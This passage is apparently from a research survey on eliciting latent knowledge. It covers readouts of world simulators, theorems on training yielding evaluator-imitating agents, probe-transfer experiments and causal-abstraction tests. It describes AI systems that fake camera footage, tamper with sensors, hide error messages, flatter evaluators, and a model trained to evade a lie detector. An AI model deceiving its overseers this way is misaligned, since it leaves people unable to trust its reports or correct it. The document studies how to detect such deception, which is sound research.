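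This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computing power than training the simulator. A method that needed much more would give developers a financial reason not to use it. With so little extra computing power, people might never learn everything the simulator contains. The rival readout would then imitate the best-informed people possible within that limit. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might show that human research can always keep up with gradient descent, but they know of no such argument.

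The builder's last proposal, called imitative generalization, is for people to adopt whatever change to their own model of the world best predicts the footage, even if research would not have led them to it. A computer searches through possible changes, estimates how well people would predict the footage after adopting each one, and penalizes changes that people find improbable. If this works, operators end up with the best model that can be found within the budget, and can label scenarios that would fool even the best-informed observer.

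But ontology mismatch can arise here too, because the best-predicting model may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room. Or the model might keep a variable called "diamond" that now stands for something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

In each of these cases, the labels are somebody's best judgement, so a readout can match them by imitating that judgement. Better judges still help, because a readout that imitates them is wrong in fewer scenarios. The breaker's examples show that such scenarios may remain, but not how common they would be.

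### Extra sensors, experiments and better judges

Other researchers have suggested ways to make more cases checkable, and the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* replies to several of them (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). One suggestion is to install sensors whose readings the simulator never has to predict, such as a hidden camera in the vault, and show those readings to the people who write the labels. The hidden camera would expose a readout that imitates someone watching the main footage. But the simulator may contain enough information to work out where the hidden camera is and what it records. A readout could then report what a person would conclude from both cameras.

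Another suggestion is to have an AI propose an experiment that would reveal the tampering afterwards, meaning a sequence of actions after which people would see that something was wrong. But the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors, and so produce suspicious results in a vault where nothing had happened. One could count only short experiments as evidence, assuming that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch.

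ARC describes how this can fail. Suppose that producing suspicious results in an untouched vault takes 200 steps, and that undoing an attack, and so exposing it, takes *N* steps if the attack itself took 10*N* + 100 steps. An attack of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, so the vault correctly looks suspicious. An attack of 3,100 steps takes 300 steps to expose, so this more thoroughly tampered vault would look safer than the untouched one.

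Developers could also train a readout in artificial worlds where they know the whole truth, as Li and colleagues did when they trained LandWM on a synthetic landscape. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, building a wide enough range of realistic worlds may be very hard. If the artificial worlds differ from the real one, a readout that reports the truth in them is not guaranteed to report it in the real world.

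The same review discusses training on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the readout will extrapolate from the series to the truth. The readout might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly more careful than any in the training data, who could still miss some tampering. Developers could label each judgement with the evaluator's level and then ask for judgements at a very high level. But a model that has learned how the data were produced may treat a level it has never seen as a sign of an error in the data.

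*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method of this kind for language models. Developers train a model on a range of levels of oversight, then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. As support, the paper cites research in which a language model's internal states helped predict whether a statement was true. That research suggests that the model has the knowledge, but not that asking it to answer for an ideal evaluator would elicit it.

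ARC claims only that these failures are possible, and says the hopes behind the proposals may hold in practice. That is a good reason to keep testing with hidden cameras and synthetic worlds, which rule out some rivals.

### A proof for trained agents

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into theorems about training an AI agent to answer questions. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the environment, the agent's decisions, and a utility, which is the quantity that training rewards. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides. In one of their examples, an AI judges whether a piece of computer code is correct. The main variables are:

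- *Y*, whether the code is correct
- *D*, the AI's answer
- *E*, the verdict of an evaluator, such as a human engineer
- *U*, the reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise.

Developers can't reward an answer for matching a fact they don't know, so the code's correctness affects the reward only through the evaluator's verdict.

The diagram also covers changes in circumstances, which alter the probabilities of some variables. For instance, the AI might start to receive code written to hide bugs. Training includes only some of the possible circumstances. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable in a set of circumstances if its actions maximize expected utility in each of them.

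Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most likely, whereas a truthful answer is true. A football referee who relies on linesmen and repeats one of their rare mistakes is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. One might therefore hope that rewarding true answers will produce an honest agent.

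Lemma 1 shows why this can fail. Suppose two goals call for the same behaviour in all training circumstances, but in some other circumstances pursuing the second goal gives very poor results by the standard of the first. Developers reward the first goal, using a training method that might produce any agent that does perfectly in training. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere also does perfectly in training, so the method might produce it. In those other circumstances, that agent does badly at what the developers wanted.

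Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to question-answering. The first goal is to give the answer most likely to be true, and the second is to give the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator is always right in training, the two goals require the same answers there, but they require different answers in any other circumstances where the evaluator is wrong. Training might therefore produce an agent that imitates the evaluator, even though every piece of feedback was correct.

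Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Suppose an engineer approves 90% of programs that have a certain bug. An agent that recognises the bug is rewarded 90% of the time if it calls the code correct and 10% of the time if it tells the truth. Theorem 5.1 guarantees that every robustly capable agent will give the false answer, whereas Theorem 5.2 shows only that a bad result is possible.

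If the agent must give a single answer, an engineer who approved only 40% of these programs would not be making a learnable mistake in this sense, because the agent would still do best by calling the code incorrect. If developers instead scored the agent on how well its stated probabilities matched the engineer's verdicts, it would do best by reporting a 40% chance that the code is correct, even if it knew the code was wrong.

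### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows that training might produce an agent that imitates the evaluator, but not how likely this is. Experiments can give some idea of how often training on easy cases carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on datasets designed to be difficult, no method tested reliably generalized from easy cases to hard ones.

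The theorem also depends on the condition that the training method is indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues mean that, as far as the developers know, training might produce any of them. It follows almost immediately that training might produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that, to justify a guarantee, developers need a reason to expect their method to favour an honest agent over an imitator that does equally well in training. A minimum standard of performance isn't such a reason, because both agents would meet it.

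The theorems also assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The theorems therefore do not cover ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch might make the problem hard even to define, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the agent's model corresponds to the question. They also do not consider questions about causes, such as why the diamond is missing.

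Theorem 5.1 also requires that the best answers depend on the circumstances, and that the agent's answer not change the environment in a way that affects its reward. The second condition holds if people score answers to a fixed set of questions. It may fail if an answer determines what the vault does next and people base the reward on the result.

### From agents to readouts

The argument for Theorem 5.2 doesn't require goals or beliefs, which a readout lacks, and Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents. The readout's output corresponds to the agent's answer, the simulator's state to what the agent observes, and the people who label the scenarios to the evaluator. If a search might return any readout that matches all the labels, it might return the human-imitating one.

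A readout has no beliefs to report, so honesty has to be defined differently for it. The closest equivalent is correctly reporting what the simulator's state implies. A readout can do this and still give a false answer if the simulator is wrong about the world.

Theorem 5.1 applies here if the search chooses the readout that best matches the labels and can find one that copies the labellers' mistakes. It doesn't apply to a located variable that designers choose in advance, such as the one LandWM reserves for soil moisture. Nobody fits that variable to labels, so it can't pick up mistakes from them, although it may still be the wrong variable.

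Besides checking a readout's answers, testers can see which parts of the simulator's state it depends on, change a variable in the simulator, and watch what happens next. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result is about methods that depend only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using this kind of evidence to tell the intended readout from the human-imitating one. But the evidence helps only if the human-imitating readout would fail the new test.

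### How a search finds the rare errors

Even if a readout is wrong about very few scenarios, a search for good plans can make those errors common among the plans the vault carries out. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 plans, and the vault can carry out any plan that the readout marks as safe for the diamond.

| Type of plan | Number | Human-imitating readout | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the diamond | 5 | Safe | Safe |
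| Loses the diamond but fakes the picture undetectably | 10 | Safe | Not safe |
| Visibly fails | 9,985 | Not safe | Not safe |

The human-imitating readout is right about 9,990 of the 10,000 plans, or 99.9%. But 10 of the 15 plans it approves are fakes. If the vault picks an approved plan at random, the owner loses the diamond two times out of three.

An ordinary test would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 300 plans has about a 74% chance of containing none of the ten fakes. If it contains one, people who label the plans by watching the predicted footage will label the fake as safe, and the readout will still appear 100% accurate.

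Trying some of the approved plans in a test vault and looking inside afterwards would be more informative. If testers tried three of the fifteen, the chance of finding the diamond all three times would be 5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13, or about 2%. This test works only if the inspection can expose the fakes and people can safely try the plans first.

A search that ranks the approved plans could do worse than a random choice among them. A plan that really protects the diamond might leave a 2% chance of a visible break-in, while a plan that plays a recording to the camera leaves none. If the search picks the plan most likely to produce good footage, it will always choose one that fakes the footage.

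*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outcomes and an agent learns to produce the ones they prefer. If people see only part of what happens, under the paper's assumptions the agent learns to produce outcomes that look good to them, even with unlimited comparisons. In one example, an AI assistant that installs software learns to hide the error messages when an installation fails.

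Lang and colleagues also ask whether it would help to know exactly what people believe when they see only part of the outcome. Sometimes this is enough to work out what they want, but not always. Suppose people see a picture of the diamond and think there is a 90% chance that it is safe. If they value a safe diamond at 10 and a secretly stolen one at 0, the picture is worth 9 to them, but it would also be worth 9 if they valued both outcomes at 9. Their reaction to the picture doesn't show whether they mind a secret theft, so the learner would have to assume that they mind it as much as a visible one.

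The rarer good plans are, the more accurate a readout must be. In the example, 9,995 plans fail to protect the diamond and 5 succeed. For 99% of the approved plans to be good, the readout could approve only about 5 in every million bad ones. To establish this by the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to try the readout on about 600,000 independent bad plans without one wrong approval, and the result would cover only the kinds of plan they had tested.

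In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for AI systems that learn what to aim for. A learned measure of success can have a low error on its test data and still lead to behaviour far worse than the best available, mainly because optimising for it changes which situations occur. They prove that a low enough test error rules this out, but no single error level is low enough for all cases.

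Improving the readout one known trick at a time helps less than its accuracy suggests. If people learned to recognise nine of the ten fakes, the readout's accuracy would rise to 99.99%, but one of the six approved plans would still be a fake, and people wouldn't know how to recognise it. ARC points out that selecting against tampering people can recognise may leave the kinds they can't.

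## Experiments on transfer from easy cases to hard ones

It has been proved that training might produce an imitator even when all the feedback is correct, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers fit readouts on cases with trustworthy labels and test them on cases where a rival would answer differently. Most of these experiments use language models instead of simulators of a physical world, and the readout is usually a probe on the model's internal state.

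### Hiding the answers from the readout

Scoring a readout requires knowing the right answers, so experimenters choose questions they can answer and use the answers to the hard ones only for grading, not for fitting. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, relate this to "sandwiching", an earlier approach in which the people who supply labels know less than the model and the people who grade the result know more.

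Only the experimenter can check the "uncheckable" cases in such an experiment. This allows transfer to be measured, but limits the hard cases to questions that somebody can answer. The hidden answers can also influence the choice of method. For example, Mallen and colleagues devised their rule for choosing which layer of the network to probe after seeing which layers transferred well. People with truly uncheckable questions couldn't do this, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail on such questions without anyone noticing until the damage was done.

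Most of the results below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a readout scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A score near 0 means the readout separates the cases well but ranks false cases above true ones.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built models that can give the right answer but sometimes give a wrong one. They took eight language models with up to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained each separately on twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 12 + 34 = 56 true and 12 + 34 = 46 false.

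Each set of questions has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The model's answers to Alice's questions match the correct answers, so a probe could learn to predict either one. A probe that learned to predict the model's answers would be a rival readout, and the test on Bob's questions would reveal this because the model's answers there can differ from the correct ones.

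The researchers measured how much of the gap between two reference probes each method recovered:

Share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53 on his hard questions when graded against the truth. The ceiling comes from a probe trained with correct labels, which scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions.

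| Probing method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| Two methods that look for consistency and use almost no labels | 54% each |

These probes are all linear but use different methods to set their weights. For a contrast pair, the researchers add each of the two possible answers to the question in turn and give the probe both resulting internal states. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. It recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions.

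Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, whereas probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on the trusted questions as at the best layer. The last layer still contained the information, since a probe trained there with correct labels for Bob's hard questions scored 0.862, almost the same as for Alice's. The later-layer probes that failed had therefore probably learned the wrong thing from Alice's questions, as would be expected from a tie between readouts.

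These results are encouraging, and *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports similar ones for Mamba, a recurrent network that carries a compressed state forward from word to word. Probes on Mamba scored above 0.70 on Bob's hard questions. But the models had been trained to give correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so they had been trained to work out what the probe was looking for. A simulator that learns only to predict camera footage gets no such training.

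Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped tracking the truth, without showing the detector any examples of this. Their detector learned what probe outputs look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged outputs that differed from them. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

Later work made this result look weaker. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. They rebuilt the test with 16 names for each role and kept most of them out of the detector's training data. For Mistral 7B, scores fell or failed to improve on every set but one. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B, average scores were about 0.9 or higher on arithmetic but close to chance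 or below on everything else. In some of those sets the model had never learned to behave differently for Bob, but the detectors also failed in two sets where it had. This leak doesn't undermine the probe results, because a name that appears in every training prompt can't help a probe tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Sensors that someone can tamper with

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a setting closer to the SmartVault. In one of its four datasets, each case is a short computer program that puts a diamond in a vault, lets a protector and a robber act, and then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. A robber can take the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard, or rewrite the function that prints the description. A language model learns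 to predict the three measurements, and the readout has to detect whether the diamond is still there.

The trusted data consist of 5,000 programs built from 29 types of action that never fool all three sensors. The other 20,000 programs also use 76 other types, and in a tenth of these programs all three sensors show the diamond as present when it is gone (a "fake positive"). Methods may use the sensor readings from all the programs, but not the true answers for the second group. Each method's score is its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones.

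The simplest methods train a model or a probe to predict the sensors, in the hope that it will be less confident about the fakes. The others make more use of how the data are arranged:

- Probing for evidence of tampering uses cases where the sensors disagree. Because a disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, the probe learns to recognise such cases and may then also recognise successful attempts.
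- "Dirtiness" probing learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look even less like the trusted cases than real positives do.
- Concept erasure removes from the internal state the direction that indicates whether all the sensors are positive, then fits a probe to what remains.
- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict each sensor everywhere, but leaves out the suspicious cases when training it to predict whether all of them are positive.

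The table compares the results with how well the model predicted single sensor readings in each dataset.

| What the readout must determine | AUROC for predicting a sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is in the vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Whether an AI in a story really earned the profit it was asked for | 0.92 | Probing for tampering did best but was far from perfect |
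| Whether a text meets a condition that triggers changes to it | 0.84 | Probing for tampering beat the simple methods but fell well short of a probe with true labels |
| Whether a program is correct, given that it passes its tests | 0.77 | No method beat the simplest ones |

For the diamond experiment, Roger and colleagues report in their main text that the four methods fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers, but their summary table shows the methods close to it. In the stories, a probe trained on the trusted cases scored significantly below 0.5, so what it had learned about honest successes tended to give the wrong answer once the AI in the story began to fake them.

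The methods did worse as the model became worse at predicting the sensors, which suggests that a readout can't recover information the model hasn't computed. They may also have done worse because the last two datasets contain no cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence, which the most successful method relies on. A robber whose trick always fooled every sensor at once wouldn't leave such evidence either.

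### What later studies found

Mallen et al. and Roger et al. used models that are small by current standards. Researchers have since tested truth probes on larger models and on test questions that differ more from the training questions.

Transfer between topics is often good when the questions only require recalling facts. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between geography, science and history for a probe that detects lies, although it used only 12 facts per subject. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a broad exam than probes trained on the exam itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but most pairs of probes from different tasks pointed in nearly unrelated directions. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that probes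 trained on trivia couldn't predict whether a model would solve arithmetic word problems.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested whether probes fail because they learn cues such as the length of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained the probe to say whether that word was right. They balanced the cases so that neither the answer's style nor the added word indicated whether the word was right. For Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary probe scored 0.77 on the trivia it was trained on and 0.65 and 0.54 on two new datasets. The balanced probe scored slightly lower on the trivia (0.76) but clearly higher on the new datasets (0.74 and 0.65). The two probes also read the model's state at different points in the text, which may explain some of the difference.

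Differences in difficulty seem to hinder transfer more than differences in topic. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi kept the subject the same and increased the number of steps needed to check a statement. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was there. But the harder statements are also longer, which may account for part of the drop. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports a similar pattern for whole models trained on one difficulty level and tested on another. Across six benchmarks, transfer got worse as the gap in difficulty grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

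The results most relevant to the human-imitating readout come from cases where a model says what a person wants to hear. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured another answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. Probes trained on plain true and false statements transferred well between facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only 0.62 at detecting these switches. They scored 0.74 on the version of the model from before it was trained as a chat assistant.

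A single probe trained on all the kinds of case did well on every one. So one direction worked for all of them, but training on plain statements didn't find it. Ying and colleagues could also explain nearly all the variation in transfer between two kinds of case by comparing the directions of two probes, one trained on each kind. But this comparison requires labels for both kinds, so it can't predict how well a readout will transfer to cases that nobody can label.

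Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness by adding a distraction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation or a change of tense reduced accuracy much less. When the researchers asked whether political statements were accurate, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

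Larger models help in some of these tests. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe scored 0.67 on the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.87 on one with 70 billion. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier result on another 70-billion-parameter model, in which a probe trained on a different kind of data detected lies told in role-play with an AUROC of 0.963.

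*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such gains. It examines published probes that were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. Accuracy rose from 7% on a model with 13 billion parameters to 55% on one with 70 billion, but 55% is only about as good as guessing. A classifier given only the wording scored 0%, so the smaller model's probe had probably learned little beyond the wording.

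### Training across levels of oversight

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two experiments on extrapolating from weaker oversight to stronger. In the first, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for "UNBIASED" writing. An AI grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with the labels shuffled. Before this training, the original model scored 82.0% with the same instruction, so the labels undid a little under half of the harm from the slanted training.

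In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Each prompt included a label, *s*, stating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing. The researchers then tested it with *s* set to 0. It agreed with wrong answers an average of 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The model learned to use the label in only six of its nine training runs.

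This is a fairly easy test of extrapolation. Whenever *s* was below 1, the honest answer earned more than the flattering one, so about half of the training range rewarded honesty, the behaviour the researchers were looking for at *s* = 0. In the SmartVault, by contrast, if a theft leaves the footage unchanged, no evaluator who relies on that footage would give the honest answer a higher reward.

### What the test cases leave out

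In experiments so far, readouts fitted on easy cases often work on harder ones, though rarely as well as readouts fitted with the right labels. They have failed most clearly where they could track another feature, such as a person's opinion, instead of the truth. The experiments lack two conditions that determine how far these results apply to a simulator where some important cases can't be checked.

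These experiments lack a real ontology mismatch. The models learned from text people wrote, and the questions are about things that text describes in familiar words. Even the simulated diamond is an object named "Diamond" in the program the model reads. The closest to a mismatch is a test by Canavan and colleagues that mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed right answer. A good readout would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the methods that didn't use correct labels for these questions were about equally confident about both.

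The other is a search for situations that fool people. Roger and colleagues wrote their tampering methods by hand and note that nothing in their data was optimised to evade detection. But *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model successfully trained to evade the paper's readout.

A high AUROC, like high accuracy, can be misleading when searching for good plans. Suppose a readout ranked safe plans for the vault above fakes with an AUROC of 0.79, like the best probe on Bob's hard questions, and its scores for both kinds of plan were normally distributed with the same spread. A safe plan would score higher than a single fake 79% of the time. But if a search found a hundred fakes for every safe plan, the safe plan would score highest only about 10% of the time.

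## Testing the variable by swapping its value between simulations

Anyone who can run the simulator can also change the located variable and let the simulation continue. If the variable stands for the diamond, setting it to "gone" should have the same consequences as losing the diamond.

### Information that nothing uses

Suppose the vault's simulator counts how often the display case has been opened. In the simulations checked, the display case opens only when someone takes the diamond, so a probe can use the counter to predict whether the diamond is there. But changing the counter would leave the scales, the guard's rounds and the footage as they were, because nothing later in the simulation depends on it. The simulator therefore doesn't use the counter as the diamond's location. If a thief took the diamond by cutting through the glass, the counter wouldn't change, and the probe would give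 the wrong answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only that the part carries the information. To find out whether the simulator uses it, researchers have to change the variable and see what else changes.

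### Two routes to the same result

Testers first have to say what should change. They can do this with a small causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the variables that cause it. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

The simulator is a causal model too, with far more variables. To compare the two, testers can intervene in the simulator, run it, and translate the result into the small model's terms. Or they can translate the intervention, carry it out in the small model, and run that instead. The small model is a causal abstraction of the simulator if both routes give the same result for every intervention that the translation covers:

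τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the simulator, *H* is the small model and *i* is an intervention in the simulator. The alignment map τ translates states of the simulator into states of the small model, and ω translates interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that an equation of this kind underlies several competing definitions, though researchers don't yet agree on which definition suits which situation.

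Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that an alignment map can be built by ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and merging values. If the vault's simulator tracked atoms, the map might ignore the dust, treat the diamond's carbon atoms as one object, and count every position inside the walls as "in the room".

Testers can't try every intervention, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which ones to try. A common choice is the interchange intervention. Testers run the simulator twice, replace the located variable's value in one run (the base) with its value from the other (the source), and let the base run continue. Because the simulator produced the new value, testers don't have to guess how it encodes "gone".

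Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the simulator gives the result that the small model predicts. For *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*:

IIA = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 if τ(*L*(*b*) with *X* set to *X*(*s*)) = *H*(*b*) with *D* set to *D*(*s*), and 0 if not]

*X* is the located variable in the simulator and *D* is the matching variable in the small model, which receives *b* and *s* in translated form. Testers usually compare only the final outcomes. The score depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. If every base were its own source, for example, no swap would change anything, and IIA would only measure how often the simulator and the small model agree without swaps.

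### Swapping in a missing diamond

For the vault, the small model could have two causes:

- *D*: the diamond is in the room at noon
- *F*: someone has already replaced the live picture with a recording of the diamond.

It could also have three effects:

- the scale under the pedestal registers a weight at 12:05 if *D* is true
- the evening inventory lists the diamond if *D* is true
- the picture at 12:05 shows the diamond if *D* or *F* is true.

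The test then has five steps:

1. Write down the small model and its predictions before making any swaps.
2. Choose a base and a source. In this base, the diamond is in the room, but a robber has already faked the picture. In the source, a thief has carried the diamond out in full view of a working camera.
3. Run both simulations to noon and copy the located variable from the source into the base, leaving the rest of the base's state alone.
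4. Let the base continue until evening.
5. Compare the scale, the picture and the inventory with the small model's predictions.

The table shows what should happen in each case, whether the located variable stands for the diamond or for the camera's picture.

| Outcome in the base run | Without the swap | If the variable is the diamond | If the variable is the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale at 12:05 | Weight | No weight | Weight |
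| Evening inventory | Diamond listed | Diamond missing | Diamond listed |
| Picture at 12:05 | Diamond | Diamond | Empty pedestal |

This pair is useful because the picture is faked, so it no longer depends on the diamond and should stay the same when the diamond disappears. If the scale, the inventory and the picture all changed, the located variable would probably be a mixture of the diamond and its image.

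Suppose testers make 200 swaps and count a match only when all three outcomes are as predicted. They get 184 matches, so the IIA is 92%. They then separate the swaps for which the diamond and the picture lead to the same predictions from those for which the predictions differ:

| Swaps | Matches | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same predictions | 148 of 150 | 99% |
| Different predictions | 36 of 50 | 72% |
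| All | 184 of 200 | 92% |

The predictions are the same mostly when the diamond is safe in both runs, since the swap should then change nothing. If the diamond is safe in six runs out of seven and testers pair the runs at random, about three quarters of the pairs are of this kind. A variable that controlled only the picture, or one that the simulator ignored, would match the prediction in all 150 of these swaps. Either could therefore reach an IIA of 75% without having anything to do with the diamond.

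The 72% is much more informative. A variable that controlled only the picture would have failed all 50 of those swaps, so this one probably controls more than the picture. But it still failed more than a quarter of them, and these are the cases where the difference matters. With only 50 swaps, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, so the testers should deliberately choose more pairs of this kind. They should also look at what the 14 failures have in common. If most involve faked pictures, the readout is least reliable in the cases where the owner most needs it.

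In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a real case in which an overall score hid a failure of this kind. They trained a small language model to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true. At one place inside the model, a candidate variable for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. They grouped inputs that could be swapped with each other successfully and found that the variable worked mainly when "A and B" was false. In those cases the final answer is the same as C, so a variable that tracks only C has the same value as the answer.

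They formed these groups after seeing the results, so a high score within a group is unsurprising. To check that the division was real, they trained a classifier to predict which group new inputs would belong to, and it succeeded. People testing the vault can partly avoid this problem by grouping the swaps in advance, according to what each rival on their list would predict.

### Finding a variable that is spread across the state

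The testers of the vault knew which part of the state to swap. In a neural network, a variable may be spread across many neurons, and each neuron may carry parts of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

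- *h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
- *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8, and it gets all four possible inputs right. We can test the hypothesis that *h*₁ stands for *p* using a base with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and a source in which both are 1. If the hypothesis is right, copying *h*₁ from the source into the base should change the output to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". This is the only one of the sixteen possible pairs that fails, so the wrong hypothesis has an IIA of 94%.

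The two neurons store *p* and *q* in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. If testers rotate the state back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly *p* and *q*. They can then swap the *p* coordinate and rotate the state forward again. This gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true", and all sixteen pairs now match.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this from examples. For each pair of runs, it rotates both states, copies a chosen number of coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the small model's prediction. The network and the small model don't change.

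Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects. The correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. They tested two small models as possible explanations of how the network does this. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the end. Both models always give the right output, so comparing outputs could not distinguish them, but swapping values did. DAS found variables for the first model's intermediate steps with an IIA of up to 1.00, while a search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. For the second model, the IIA with DAS was only about 0.5, no better than chance.

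These scores come from the same data that the researchers used to fit the rotation. A fitted rotation needs to be tested on fresh pairs, just as a fitted probe does. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses one set of pairs to find candidate locations, another to choose settings and a third for the final score. Its method also shortens the search by measuring the effect of a swap at each location, comparing it with the effect that the small model predicts, and running DAS only at the most promising locations. On two tasks, this was about 3.6 and 20 times faster than a full search, with similar accuracy.

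Even a perfect IIA can be misleading about what the network stores. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a set of coordinates that seemed to record whether one word implies the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But another rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words at that point, not the relation between them. When the researchers tried to split the variable for a matching pair of objects in the same way, the IIA was no better than chance.

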